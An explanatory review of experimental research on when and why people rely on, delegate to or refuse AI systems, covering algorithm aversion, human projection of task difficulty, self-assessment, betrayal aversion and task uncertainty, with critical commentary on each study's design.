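*Mind the Gap!* studied the question with a more realistic task. Thirty-two professional writers who knew both English and Spanish wrote one advertisement in each language for the World Wildlife Fund, a conservation charity. Half started in English and half in Spanish. Writers of the most persuasive advertisements earned a bonus. The writers could use an assistant based on Llama 3.1, a small 2024 model that followed instructions better in English than in Spanish.

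Writers who started in English asked the assistant to draft text 28 times while working on their English advertisement. Those who had already written in Spanish asked 10 times, although the assistant's English was just as good. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a weaker experience with the assistant in Spanish discouraged people from using it in English.

The writers who started in English used the drafting feature more than the other group in both languages. Carry-over would produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that the English-first group may have included a few more people who liked drafting with AI. With only 16 writers in each group, chance could easily create such an imbalance. Data on how much each writer used AI before the experiment would have helped to separate the two explanations.

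The writers who avoided the assistant in English may have been reacting to irrelevant experience, but their advertisements were not measurably less persuasive. In a follow-up experiment, 720 people each read an advertisement or the charity's mission statement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were about the same whichever group of writers had produced the advertisement.

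### What people infer from a single answer

Users also must guess how an AI will handle questions they have never asked it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then revise their estimate.

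For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but it was fairly predictable which pairs would change it. A small language model trained on their responses could identify, about 81% of the time, which of two pairs would change someone's estimate. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not affect expectations about arithmetic.

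People were more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted probabilities of 46% and 32%. An ideal learner who expects right answers should also react more strongly to a wrong one, so this need not be a bias.

People who generalise selectively can still misjudge what a model can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a better one that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who correctly identifies the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. If she concludes that the better model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. She over-relies on it because its pattern of abilities is unlike a person's.

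The researchers argue that this happened with real models when mistakes were serious. They compared eight models by how closely each one's performance matched predictions of what people would expect from it. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but lowest when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure of an answer before relying on it.

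The high-stakes result doesn't show that people would come to more harm by using GPT-4 than by using weaker models. The eight scores differed by little more than one percentage point and came from only 500 pairs of questions. At those stakes, the score also depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the answers a model got wrong, and hardly at all on how many it got wrong. If people trusted 62% of any model's mistakes, they would trust about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions from a model with a 10% error rate and about 25 from one with a 40% error rate, yet both models would get nearly the same score. The result does suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of weaker models.

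### Judging AI by what people find hard

People judge one another partly by the difficulty of the task. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people apply the same standard to AI when deciding which of its answers are informative. They call this human projection.

The standard makes sense for people. Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 70% and 20%. A teacher who starts out thinking a student is equally likely to be strong or weak should update as follows.

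| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a hard question | 75% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 58% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 33% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 14% |

The same reasoning misleads a user if the questions that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people. In the researchers' model, a user's estimate of how hard a task is for an AI is a weighted average of its true difficulty for the AI and its difficulty for people. The more weight she puts on human difficulty, the more she overreacts when the AI fails at something easy for people.

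Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. A 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success had almost no relation to how many people solved each one. Participants expected a strong relation. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, they expected ChatGPT's chance of solving it to fall by about 3 points, roughly half the 6.5-point fall they expected for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

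### All-or-nothing adoption

Projection should make it hard to use an AI for only some tasks. If a user sees an AI outperform people on hard problems, she infers that it is highly capable and expects it to outperform them on easy problems too. In the researchers' model, a user who keeps reasoning this way ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when splitting the tasks between people and the AI would be best.

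To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each. Participants saw the result of each choice, then chose who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

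Some participants used an AI that had a name and appeared to type out its answers. At the end, 34% of them chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice. Other participants used the same AI presented as an impersonal "black box". Of these, 15% chose the AI for everything at the end and 73% made the best choice. The human-like presentation therefore seems to have encouraged over-reliance, although most participants in both groups learned to divide the work correctly.

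Projection is probably not the only reason participants chose the AI for everything. The AI was only slightly worse than people on easy problems, and each participant saw only 30 of them. A participant who gave 15 to people and 15 to the AI would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time by luck. Participants also lost only 1.2 right answers on average by using the AI for ten easy problems, whereas they would have lost 4.3 by refusing it for ten hard ones. But luck would have affected both groups alike, so it cannot easily explain why the presentation made such a difference.

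### When strange mistakes drive users away

Projection can also cause under-reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot that occasionally answers the wrong question. They collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing. Parents rated both answers in a pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was stranger by human standards. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, advice on baby food.

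The researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents either the more reasonable mistakes or the stranger ones. Those who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the others did. When offered a link to the chatbot or to a set of parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Few people in either group later used it, about 6 (1.3%) of those who saw the stranger mistakes and about 15 (3.3%) of the others.

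Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so some of the parents who turned away from it probably missed good advice. A strange mistake may also do less damage than a plausible one, because a parent who asked about car seats will not act on advice about baby food. But the participants saw only failures, which the researchers had chosen, and they might have reacted less strongly if they had also seen ordinary successful answers.

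### Whether these findings apply to newer models

ChatGPT's 2023 results and GPT-4's 2024 results are a poor guide to where current models fail. If newer models rarely fail at things people find easy, a user who judges them by how hard a task is for people will make fewer serious mistakes, even if her reasoning has not changed. The three-task experiment is less dated in this respect because Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers instead of relying on a particular model.

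People seem to have kept projecting human traits onto a later model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose when acting on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment does not show whether people also misjudged how often GPT-4o was right, but it suggests that a user may hand a decision to an agent because she wrongly expects it to choose as a person would.

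## Experiments on self-assessment and the wish to keep control

Even a user who knows how accurate an AI is can delegate badly, because the delegation rule compares the AI's accuracy with her own. The average lawyer in the drafting example gives up $30 per draft if she declines the good assistant. She might decline it because she overrates her own accuracy, or because she knows her accuracy but is willing to pay that much to make the decision herself.

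The refusal looks the same in both cases, but better information would change her choice only in the first. In the second, she is arguably accepting a loss to get something she wants. Either could explain why people in the laboratory market who could identify a good AI still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions.

### People who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overestimate their own performance rely less on AI. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. After six questions, four of which the AI got right, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers used these estimates to sort participants into three groups.

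| Participant's estimate | Final answers right | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on AI. The people who overestimated themselves would have gained from following the AI more, since copying all its answers would have made them right 67% of the time.

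But the causation could run the other way. Suppose two equally confident participants expect to get four questions right. One takes a piece of good advice and gets four right, while the other declines it and gets three. The second counts as having overestimated herself, but only because she declined the advice.

The last column of the table also fits poorly with overconfidence. Overconfident people should stick to their first answer whether it is right or wrong, but those who overestimated themselves kept a right answer against bad advice only 27% of the time. Sorting people by their final scores would produce both the rejection of good advice and the acceptance of bad advice, because both lower the score. A better test would sort participants using one set of questions and measure their reliance on advice using another.

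### What happened when people learned their real performance

About half the participants then took a short tutorial in which they answered four more questions, saw the correct answers and read explanations of their mistakes. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone finished with another set of six questions.

He and colleagues looked at the 87 people who took the tutorial and whose first estimate had been wrong. The average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% of answers right to 51%, not a statistically significant change. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that these people discovered they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and began to overrate themselves relative to it.

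Luck could produce much the same pattern. A person who does well on six questions by luck has probably scored more than she expected, so she counts as having underestimated herself. Her luck is unlikely to last, so her score should fall on the next six with or without a tutorial. Both groups did end up fairly close to 57%, the average for all participants over both sets. The estimates should also have improved without a tutorial, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

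The participants without a tutorial could have shown how much of the change was due to luck, but the researchers left them out of the before-and-after comparison. The final scores of people with and without the tutorial did not differ significantly. The study is therefore weak evidence that correcting people's self-assessment helps those who overrate themselves or harms those who underrate themselves.

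### Knowing which answers to doubt

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) use "metaknowledge" to mean a person's knowledge of which cases she will get wrong. She may lack it even if she knows her average accuracy. The researchers had 449 people classify 100 photographs, choosing from ten options for each and earning 5 cents per right answer. Some participants could delegate any photograph to an AI image classifier. The researchers told them its overall accuracy, but not which photographs it was likely to get wrong.

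| Who did the work | Photographs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The AI delegated a photograph whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This worked well because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Its scores implied that it would be right on about 77 of the 100 photographs, which matched its actual result.

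If participants had delegated exactly the photographs they would have got wrong, they would have been right 89.9% of the time on average. Perfect metaknowledge would therefore have raised their accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Being able to delegate actually raised it by only about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They would have done better by delegating everything.

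Participants delegated sensibly when photographs were fairly easy. They delegated about 2% of those everyone could identify and about 18% of those that 70% of people could identify. But the rate barely changed for harder photographs. When only 20% of people could identify a photograph, participants delegated it about 17% of the time, so at least 60% of them must have kept it and got it wrong.

In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each photograph, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For another group, the computer delegated those photographs automatically. People delegated much more in both groups, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 points with the advice and 2.7 points with the automatic rule. Only the gain from the automatic rule was statistically significant. Fügener and colleagues conclude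 that people were willing to work with the AI but couldn't judge their own abilities.

Judging by their ratings, participants knew more about their limits than this conclusion implies. In the group without advice, people who kept a photograph were right 43% of the time when they gave it the lowest rating, and 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the higher ones. Part of their problem was therefore that they kept photographs they knew they were unsure about, even though the AI was right far more often on average.

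Acting on those doubts helped less than one might expect. People were still wrong about 13% of the time when they felt most certain, and under the rule they were to keep those photographs. The AI also tended to get the same photographs wrong as people did. The 89.9% figure implies that it was right on only about 64% of the photographs that people working alone got wrong, well below its average of 77%.

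The experiment dates from 2018, and image classifiers have improved since. Metaknowledge matters most when a person and an AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If an AI almost never fails at a task, a user can delegate every case and lose little by not knowing where she is likely to err.

### Information about the task and the AI

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether better information helps people choose which cases to delegate. Their 240 participants used age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They first decided which cases to delegate to an AI, then answered all 12 themselves, so the researchers knew how each participant would have done on the cases they delegated. Erlei and colleagues could not measure this in their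 laboratory market.

One group of participants could look up how incomes varied with each characteristic, for example how many people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people. A third could look up both, and a fourth could look up neither. The table compares the first three groups with the fourth.

| Information available | Change in accuracy, with delegated cases counted by the AI's answer | Change in cases delegated, out of 12 |
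|---|---|---|
| Incomes | +1.7 points | −0.9 |
| AI accuracy | +2.5 points | +1.0 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.7 |

Only the gain from having both kinds of information was statistically significant, at slightly less than one extra right answer in 12. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so they could have gained simply by delegating more. But people with both kinds of information delegated slightly fewer cases than people who knew only about the AI's accuracy, and still did almost 5 points better. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this group chose better cases to delegate.

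The income figures could also have improved participants' own answers, which would raise their scores even if they delegated no better. That is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because people who saw only the income figures improved by just 1.7 points.

In the laboratory market, by contrast, test scores helped people find better systems but not decide when to delegate. Those scores described each system as a whole, whereas Spitzer and colleagues showed people where a single system was strong and weak, the kind of information Gans's model predicts will be valuable. People also need to know how hard each case is for them, and the income figures may have helped participants judge that.

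### Refusing people as well as machines

People who decline a better AI may dislike handing over decisions to anyone. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human agent.

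This comparison undermines a common reading of earlier experiments as evidence that people distrust machines. Suppose participants should delegate every decision, but delegate only 70% when the agent is an AI and 60% when it is an equally good person. A researcher who offered only the AI would see a shortfall of 30 points and might blame distrust of machines. But the shortfall with the human agent is 40 points, so the reluctance to delegate need not come from such distrust. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much of so-called algorithm aversion is a general preference for making one's own decisions. If so, a supplier that publishes more evidence of its AI's accuracy may do little to win over these users.

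However, overconfidence would also make people refuse both agents. A participant can accept that an agent does better than most people and still believe she is an exception.

The comparison also shows only that any distrust people have of machines is weaker than whatever puts them off delegating to another person. In an office, for example, someone who hands work to a colleague may have to negotiate over it and protect the relationship. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to AI takes less of this interpersonal effort.

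Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, also found more demand for delegating to an AI than to a person in two experiments on moral decisions with 5,639 participants. Distrust of machines may still matter in some settings, but researchers cannot infer it just from people's refusal to use an AI.

### Betrayal aversion

Fear of betrayal could be one reason people prefer an AI agent to a human one. Betrayal aversion means that a loss feels worse when a trusted person causes it. A client might accept a 10% chance of losing her savings in a market crash but refuse a 10% chance that her adviser will steal them. The size and probability of the loss are the same in both cases, so expected earnings cannot explain her choice.

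Economists usually test for betrayal aversion by comparing a risk that another person creates with one that comes from chance. The comparison is difficult because the two situations may also differ in other ways. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a laboratory study, raises the possibility that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, contributed to earlier results.

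*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo et al., 2025) compared human and algorithmic advisers in an experimental financial market where both carried the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human, and this reluctance cut their later earnings by 20%. The researchers found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm and no such loss of earnings. A general dislike of losses cannot easily explain the difference, because it should have affected both groups.

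Betrayal aversion can therefore make an AI more attractive even if it performs no better. Suppose a human adviser and an AI are equally likely to cheat, but the human invests slightly more skilfully. A client who fears betrayal by the human may choose the AI and earn less. Judged by her earnings, she relies too much on the AI, even though she may have assessed both advisers' abilities correctly.

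The result may not apply to every AI service. Participants in the data-leak experiment did report feeling betrayed, and users may feel betrayed by the company behind an AI even if they feel nothing towards the software. An AI that talks like a human adviser might also provoke a stronger reaction than one that only manages a portfolio.

### Paying someone else to decide

Some people would rather not make their own decisions. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, gave about 800 people a series of choices between gambles. People could pay to copy the choice of an earlier participant. The fee was either 10 pence (about 1.5% of average earnings) or £1 (about 15%), depending on the session.

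In the easiest task, participants chose between two bets on a coin toss that were identical except that heads and tails were swapped. No expert could improve on a random choice, but a surprisingly large share of participants delegated the decision anyway. Many did so even when they couldn't see how much earlier participants had earned, so they were not simply trying to copy someone who had been lucky. The researchers conclude that these people wanted to shift the blame for a bad outcome, or more generally to avoid deciding.

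More participants delegated when they had to build a whole portfolio of gambles, which suggests that some wanted to save effort. Others picked a person with high past earnings but a poor record of decisions. The researchers found no evidence that people delegated because it made them more comfortable with risk.

The blame-shifting explanation rests on ruling out the other motives considered, so it is less secure than a direct measurement would be. Some participants may have delegated out of curiosity, or because they didn't notice that the two bets were equivalent. The experiment does show that not everyone wants to keep control. It also showed no clear link between how well people chose gambles and whether they delegated, so those who most needed help were not clearly more likely to seek it.

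According to Freer and colleagues, an earlier study by Holzmeister and colleagues found that Swedish finance professionals and members of the public delegated investments more often to an algorithm than to a person. People in that study who tended to shift blame were more likely to delegate. If investors do want someone to blame, few seemed put off by the lack of a human adviser, even though an algorithm cannot apologise or lose its job.

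### Founders who agree about AI but delegate differently

Managers often decide whether employees and customers will deal with an AI. Colaiacovo and Koning (2026), in *Delegating to AI*, surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups about customer service. They asked each founder how often an AI could handle customers' questions as well as a skilled person, and how likely the founder would be to delegate the work to each of three options. The average likelihood was 42% for people alone, 74% for people working with AI, and 39% for AI alone. The most popular option is closer to consultation than to delegation, because a person still works on the answer.

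The researchers then showed some founders optimistic information about AI's performance in customer service and others pessimistic information. Founders who saw the optimistic version rated the AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than the others and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. If the information affected willingness only by changing beliefs about performance, each one-point increase in believed performance raised willingness by about 0.8 points.

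That is a strong effect, but founders' beliefs after seeing the information still explained only a minority of the variation in their willingness to delegate. Better evidence can make the average founder more willing to delegate, even though founders who agree about the AI's performance still differ in their willingness for other reasons.

Those other reasons include beliefs as well as preferences. Two founders may both believe that an AI can handle half of all questions as well as a skilled person. One may expect it to do slightly worse on the rest, while the other expects it to insult customers and drive them away. The survey question about performance would not capture this difference. Founders may also have given imprecise answers to both questions, which would make beliefs seem to explain less than they do. Since the decision was hypothetical, their answers may not match what they would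 do in their own companies.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they doubt the algorithms' ability from people who dislike choosing them. A researcher studying delegation also has to account for what people believe about their own ability and how they feel about handing a decision to anyone. None of the designs in the table separates all four factors.

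| Design | What it can isolate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an AI that people know is good | Refusal that hidden quality cannot explain | Overconfidence, the wish for control and dislike of AI |
| Offering equally good AI and human agents | The difference in people's attitudes to the two | Overconfidence and the wish for control |
| Equal risks of betrayal by a human and an algorithm | The extra dislike of betrayal by a person | Feelings about the software and about its supplier |
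| Delegating a choice that involves no skill | Delegation that expected earnings cannot explain | Blame shifting, curiosity and confusion |
| Randomly assigned information about AI performance | The effect of changing people's beliefs about the AI | Preferences and all other beliefs |

The designs that compare agents work only if participants believe what the researchers tell them. A participant who suspects that the human adviser is more likely to cheat than the experimenter says will avoid that adviser for that reason, and the researcher will mistake this choice for a preference.

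An experimenter could separate more of these causes by measuring them in the same person. She could first ask participants to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, and pay them for accurate estimates. She could then offer to replace each participant's answer with a random draw that has a known chance of winning the same prize, and raise that chance until the participant accepts. She could then repeat the offer with an AI and with a human agent, each with a known chance of being right.

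Suppose a lawyer who is right 57% of the time estimates her chance at 60%. She accepts the random draw once it offers a 65% chance of being right, but she requires 72% from the AI and 75% from the human agent. She overrates herself by 3 points and demands 5 more to give up her own answer. Compared with the random draw, she demands another 7 points to let the AI decide and another 10 to let the human agent decide. An experiment that offered her only an AI with a 70% chance of being right would show that she refused, but not how much each of these factors contributed.

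## Experiments on task uncertainty, difficulty and stakes

Whether the lawyer should delegate also depends on the task. She may call a task hard or uncertain for several reasons, and each affects the delegation rule differently.

| Property of the task | Example | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know the outcome yet | How a court will read a clause next year | Lowers both her own and the AI's chance of being right, and narrows the gap between them |
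| Difficulty for the person | A 300-page contract due tonight | Lowers only her own chance |
| Difficulty for the AI | A contract that lacks a sentence it should contain | Lowers only the AI's chance |
| Cost of an error | A mistake in a contract worth millions | Changes how much the gap is worth compared with the cost of using the AI |

Suppose the AI answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the lawyer 70%. If a coin toss decided half of all cases, the AI would be right 65% of the time and the lawyer 60%. Delegating would still be more accurate, but the AI's advantage would fall from 10 percentage points to 5, so delegating would not be worthwhile if it cost more than 5% of the value of a right answer. Some reluctance to delegate unpredictable tasks can therefore be sensible.

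Experimenters have often varied several of these properties together. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, warns that people may rely on AI more when they find a task hard, so the experiments' results may not apply to tasks that people do better than the AI.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known experiments on refusing a better forecaster used simple statistical models. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They used data such as test scores and interview ratings to forecast each student's success as a percentile of the class. Before the main task, some made 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 forecasts by a model, some did both and some did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts also learned the true results.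 Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own forecasts. The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

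Seeing the model's errors reduced participants' confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own errors, which were larger. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use a better algorithm, and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

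Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because it missed by 23 percentiles on average and participants may have expected better. Their mistake was to conclude that their own forecasts would be more accurate. Luck made the model's advantage harder to see in the admissions study, where about a third of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw their own do at least as well. In the airline task, nearly everyone saw the model do better. Among those who did, the drop in the model's popularity was not statistically significant in the first airline study, but it was in a replication with 1,036 people.

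### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. People estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicted how popular a song would be, then received advice and could revise their answer. They relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other advisers, and participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. The participants also had not seen the algorithm fail. In the admissions study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts were also more confident in the model than in themselves.

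The two designs also measure different behaviour. In one, people could move their estimates part of the way towards an algorithm's, while in the other, the admissions officers had to delegate all ten forecasts or none. Someone might take an algorithm's advice but refuse to let it make the decision.

### Why people trust themselves with unpredictable tasks

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The step from exactly right to slightly wrong bothers them more than the step from wrong to slightly more wrong. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes this as

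*dissatisfaction = error^α*

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, dissatisfaction is the square root of the error, so an error of 4 feels only twice as bad as an error of 1.

Suppose a shop manager and an algorithm each forecast daily demand for a product. The algorithm always gets the usual figure for that day right, while the manager misjudges it by two units one day in five. Demand equals the usual figure when it is predictable and falls one unit above or below that figure at random when it is not. In the unpredictable case, the algorithm still forecasts the usual figure and is always off by one, while the manager guesses high or low.

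| Demand | Forecaster | Exactly right | Average error | Average dissatisfaction (α = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Algorithm | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable | Manager | 80% | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Unpredictable | Manager | 45% | 1.2 | 0.81 |

The manager's forecasts are worse on average in both cases. But when demand is unpredictable, she still prefers them because they are sometimes exactly right. If each unit of error costs the shop the same amount, her preference raises its losses by 20%.

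Dietvorst and Bharti tested this account in nine studies with 4,820 participants. According to Chicago Booth's article on the research, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but people became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the outcome became less predictable. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they were more likely to get a perfect answer themselves.

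That belief can be wrong. In the admissions study, the model came within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, and participants about 14%. A participant who kept her own forecasts in the hope of a near-perfect one was therefore less likely to get it. A supplier could correct this belief by publishing how often its system is nearly right as well as its average error, but that would not persuade a user who really is more likely than the system to be exactly right.

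### How much the wish to be exactly right explains

Dietvorst isolated this preference by varying the pattern of a model's errors while keeping its average payoff the same. In one experiment, 501 people predicted the output of a number machine for 20 rounds and saw a model's predictions alongside their own. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their pay in one more round, at $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error. The model was always off by one for half of the participants, and for the rest it was exactly right half the time and off by two half the time. The average payoff from either version was 90 cents.

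Only 36% of participants chose the model that was always off by one, while 51% chose the model that was often exactly right. Almost all of them would have earned more with either model, since their own practice predictions were off by 1.77 on average. The way the model erred explains about 15 percentage points of the 64% refusal rate for the first model, so something else must explain most of the refusals. Some people may also have taken 20 misses in a row as a sign that the model was faulty.

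In another experiment, participants chose between a model that was exactly right on six of nine practice rounds and one that was never exactly right but made fewer large errors. Pay fell with the square of the error, so the second model paid about 6 cents more on average (roughly $1.07). Even so, 87% of participants chose the first.

But people do not always choose the model that is exactly right more often. When one model was always off by one and another was exactly right on two rounds in ten but off by four or eight on the rest, 92% chose the first, although both paid the same on average. Under the formula, only someone with an α below about 0.13 would choose the second. Their choice suggests that people also care about the size of large errors.

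Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of error. In a contest that rewards only the exact answer, a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right is better than one who is always close but never exact. The preference is more harmful in medicine or stock control, where one large error can do more damage than several small ones.

### Diagnosing the present and predicting the future

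Researchers call a task diagnostic if it asks about a present state and prognostic if it asks about a future one. Checking whether a contract limits the supplier's liability is diagnostic, while predicting whether the supplier will break the contract is prognostic. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) studied both kinds of task in a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, and also varied complexity, meaning how much information a participant had to handle.

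Participants relied on the AI more when tasks were complex and uncertain, but their reliance was appropriate less often. Their stated trust in the AI did not depend on complexity or uncertainty, so a survey of trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

This seems to contradict Dietvorst and Bharti, whose participants relied on the algorithm less as uncertainty increased. The results may differ because a large amount of information makes a task harder for the person, who may reasonably hope that an AI can process it better, while an unpredictable outcome is a problem for the AI too. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants thought their own guesses might do better. A lawyer might therefore ask an AI for help with a very long contract but trust her own hunch about how a judge will rule.

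People's own ability may also explain part of the apparent effect of complexity. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyses cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, using data from six trip-planning conditions, apparently from the same experiment. Participants' final accuracy in those cases ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but it had varied in much the same way before they saw the advice, so the range is weak evidence that bad advice did more damage on some tasks than on others. On average, participants were right 47.3% of the time before the wrong advice and 45.7% after it. Once the analysis adjusted for initial accuracy, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant, and uncertainty had no detectable effect.

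This finding weakens the case that complexity makes people especially vulnerable to bad advice. It doesn't show whether people used the AI well when it was right, so they may still have relied on it more often for complex tasks. A researcher who measures only final answers can wrongly blame the AI for errors caused by the difficulty of the task.

Prediction also delays feedback, which a single session cannot capture. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that AI forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease will progress reach months or years ahead, so doctors get no immediate feedback to correct their trust in the system. A doctor who over-relies on a poor forecasting system could treat many patients before the first outcomes are known.

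### Expertise under uncertainty

Expertise makes a person more accurate on her own, which is a reason to delegate less, but it may also help her recognise cases the AI will get wrong. In a portfolio-management experiment, Zhao and Gao (2025), in *Experts, Novices, and AI*, tested how these effects depend on how uncertain the environment is. Expertise helped people delegate effectively when the environment was uncertain but hindered them when uncertainty was low. Novices gained more than experts from delegating in the low-uncertainty environment, but could lose more from delegating poorly in the uncertain one.

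A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in a calm market the AI makes the right choice 95% of the time and an expert 85%. An expert who keeps 30% of the decisions for herself lowers her accuracy to 92%, while a novice who delegates everything is right 95% of the time. Now suppose that in a turbulent market the AI is right 80% of the time on half of the decisions and 30% on the other half, while the expert is right 60% of the time on both. If she can tell the two halves apart, she delegates only the first half and is right 70% of the time. A novice who cannot tell them apart and delegates everything is right 55% of the time.

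Expertise can also do harm. The professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert may know more about an algorithm's weaknesses and still overrule it too often. Professionals therefore benefit from their expertise only if it includes some knowledge of the AI's mistakes and not just of the subject.

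### Errors on easy and hard tasks

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people lost more confidence in an AI when it failed at something easy for humans. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors also make people less willing to pay for the AI's help.

In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them.

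| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the tool's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate times 50 cents. It overstates what participants should have bid, because they had to write the description themselves and might have done it badly. If participants expected their descriptions to work 60% of the time with a perfect tool, they should have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents. The actual bids fell only half as much, although the researchers had told everyone how many errors the tool had made. On this assumption, participants bid about right for a good tool and too much for a bad one.

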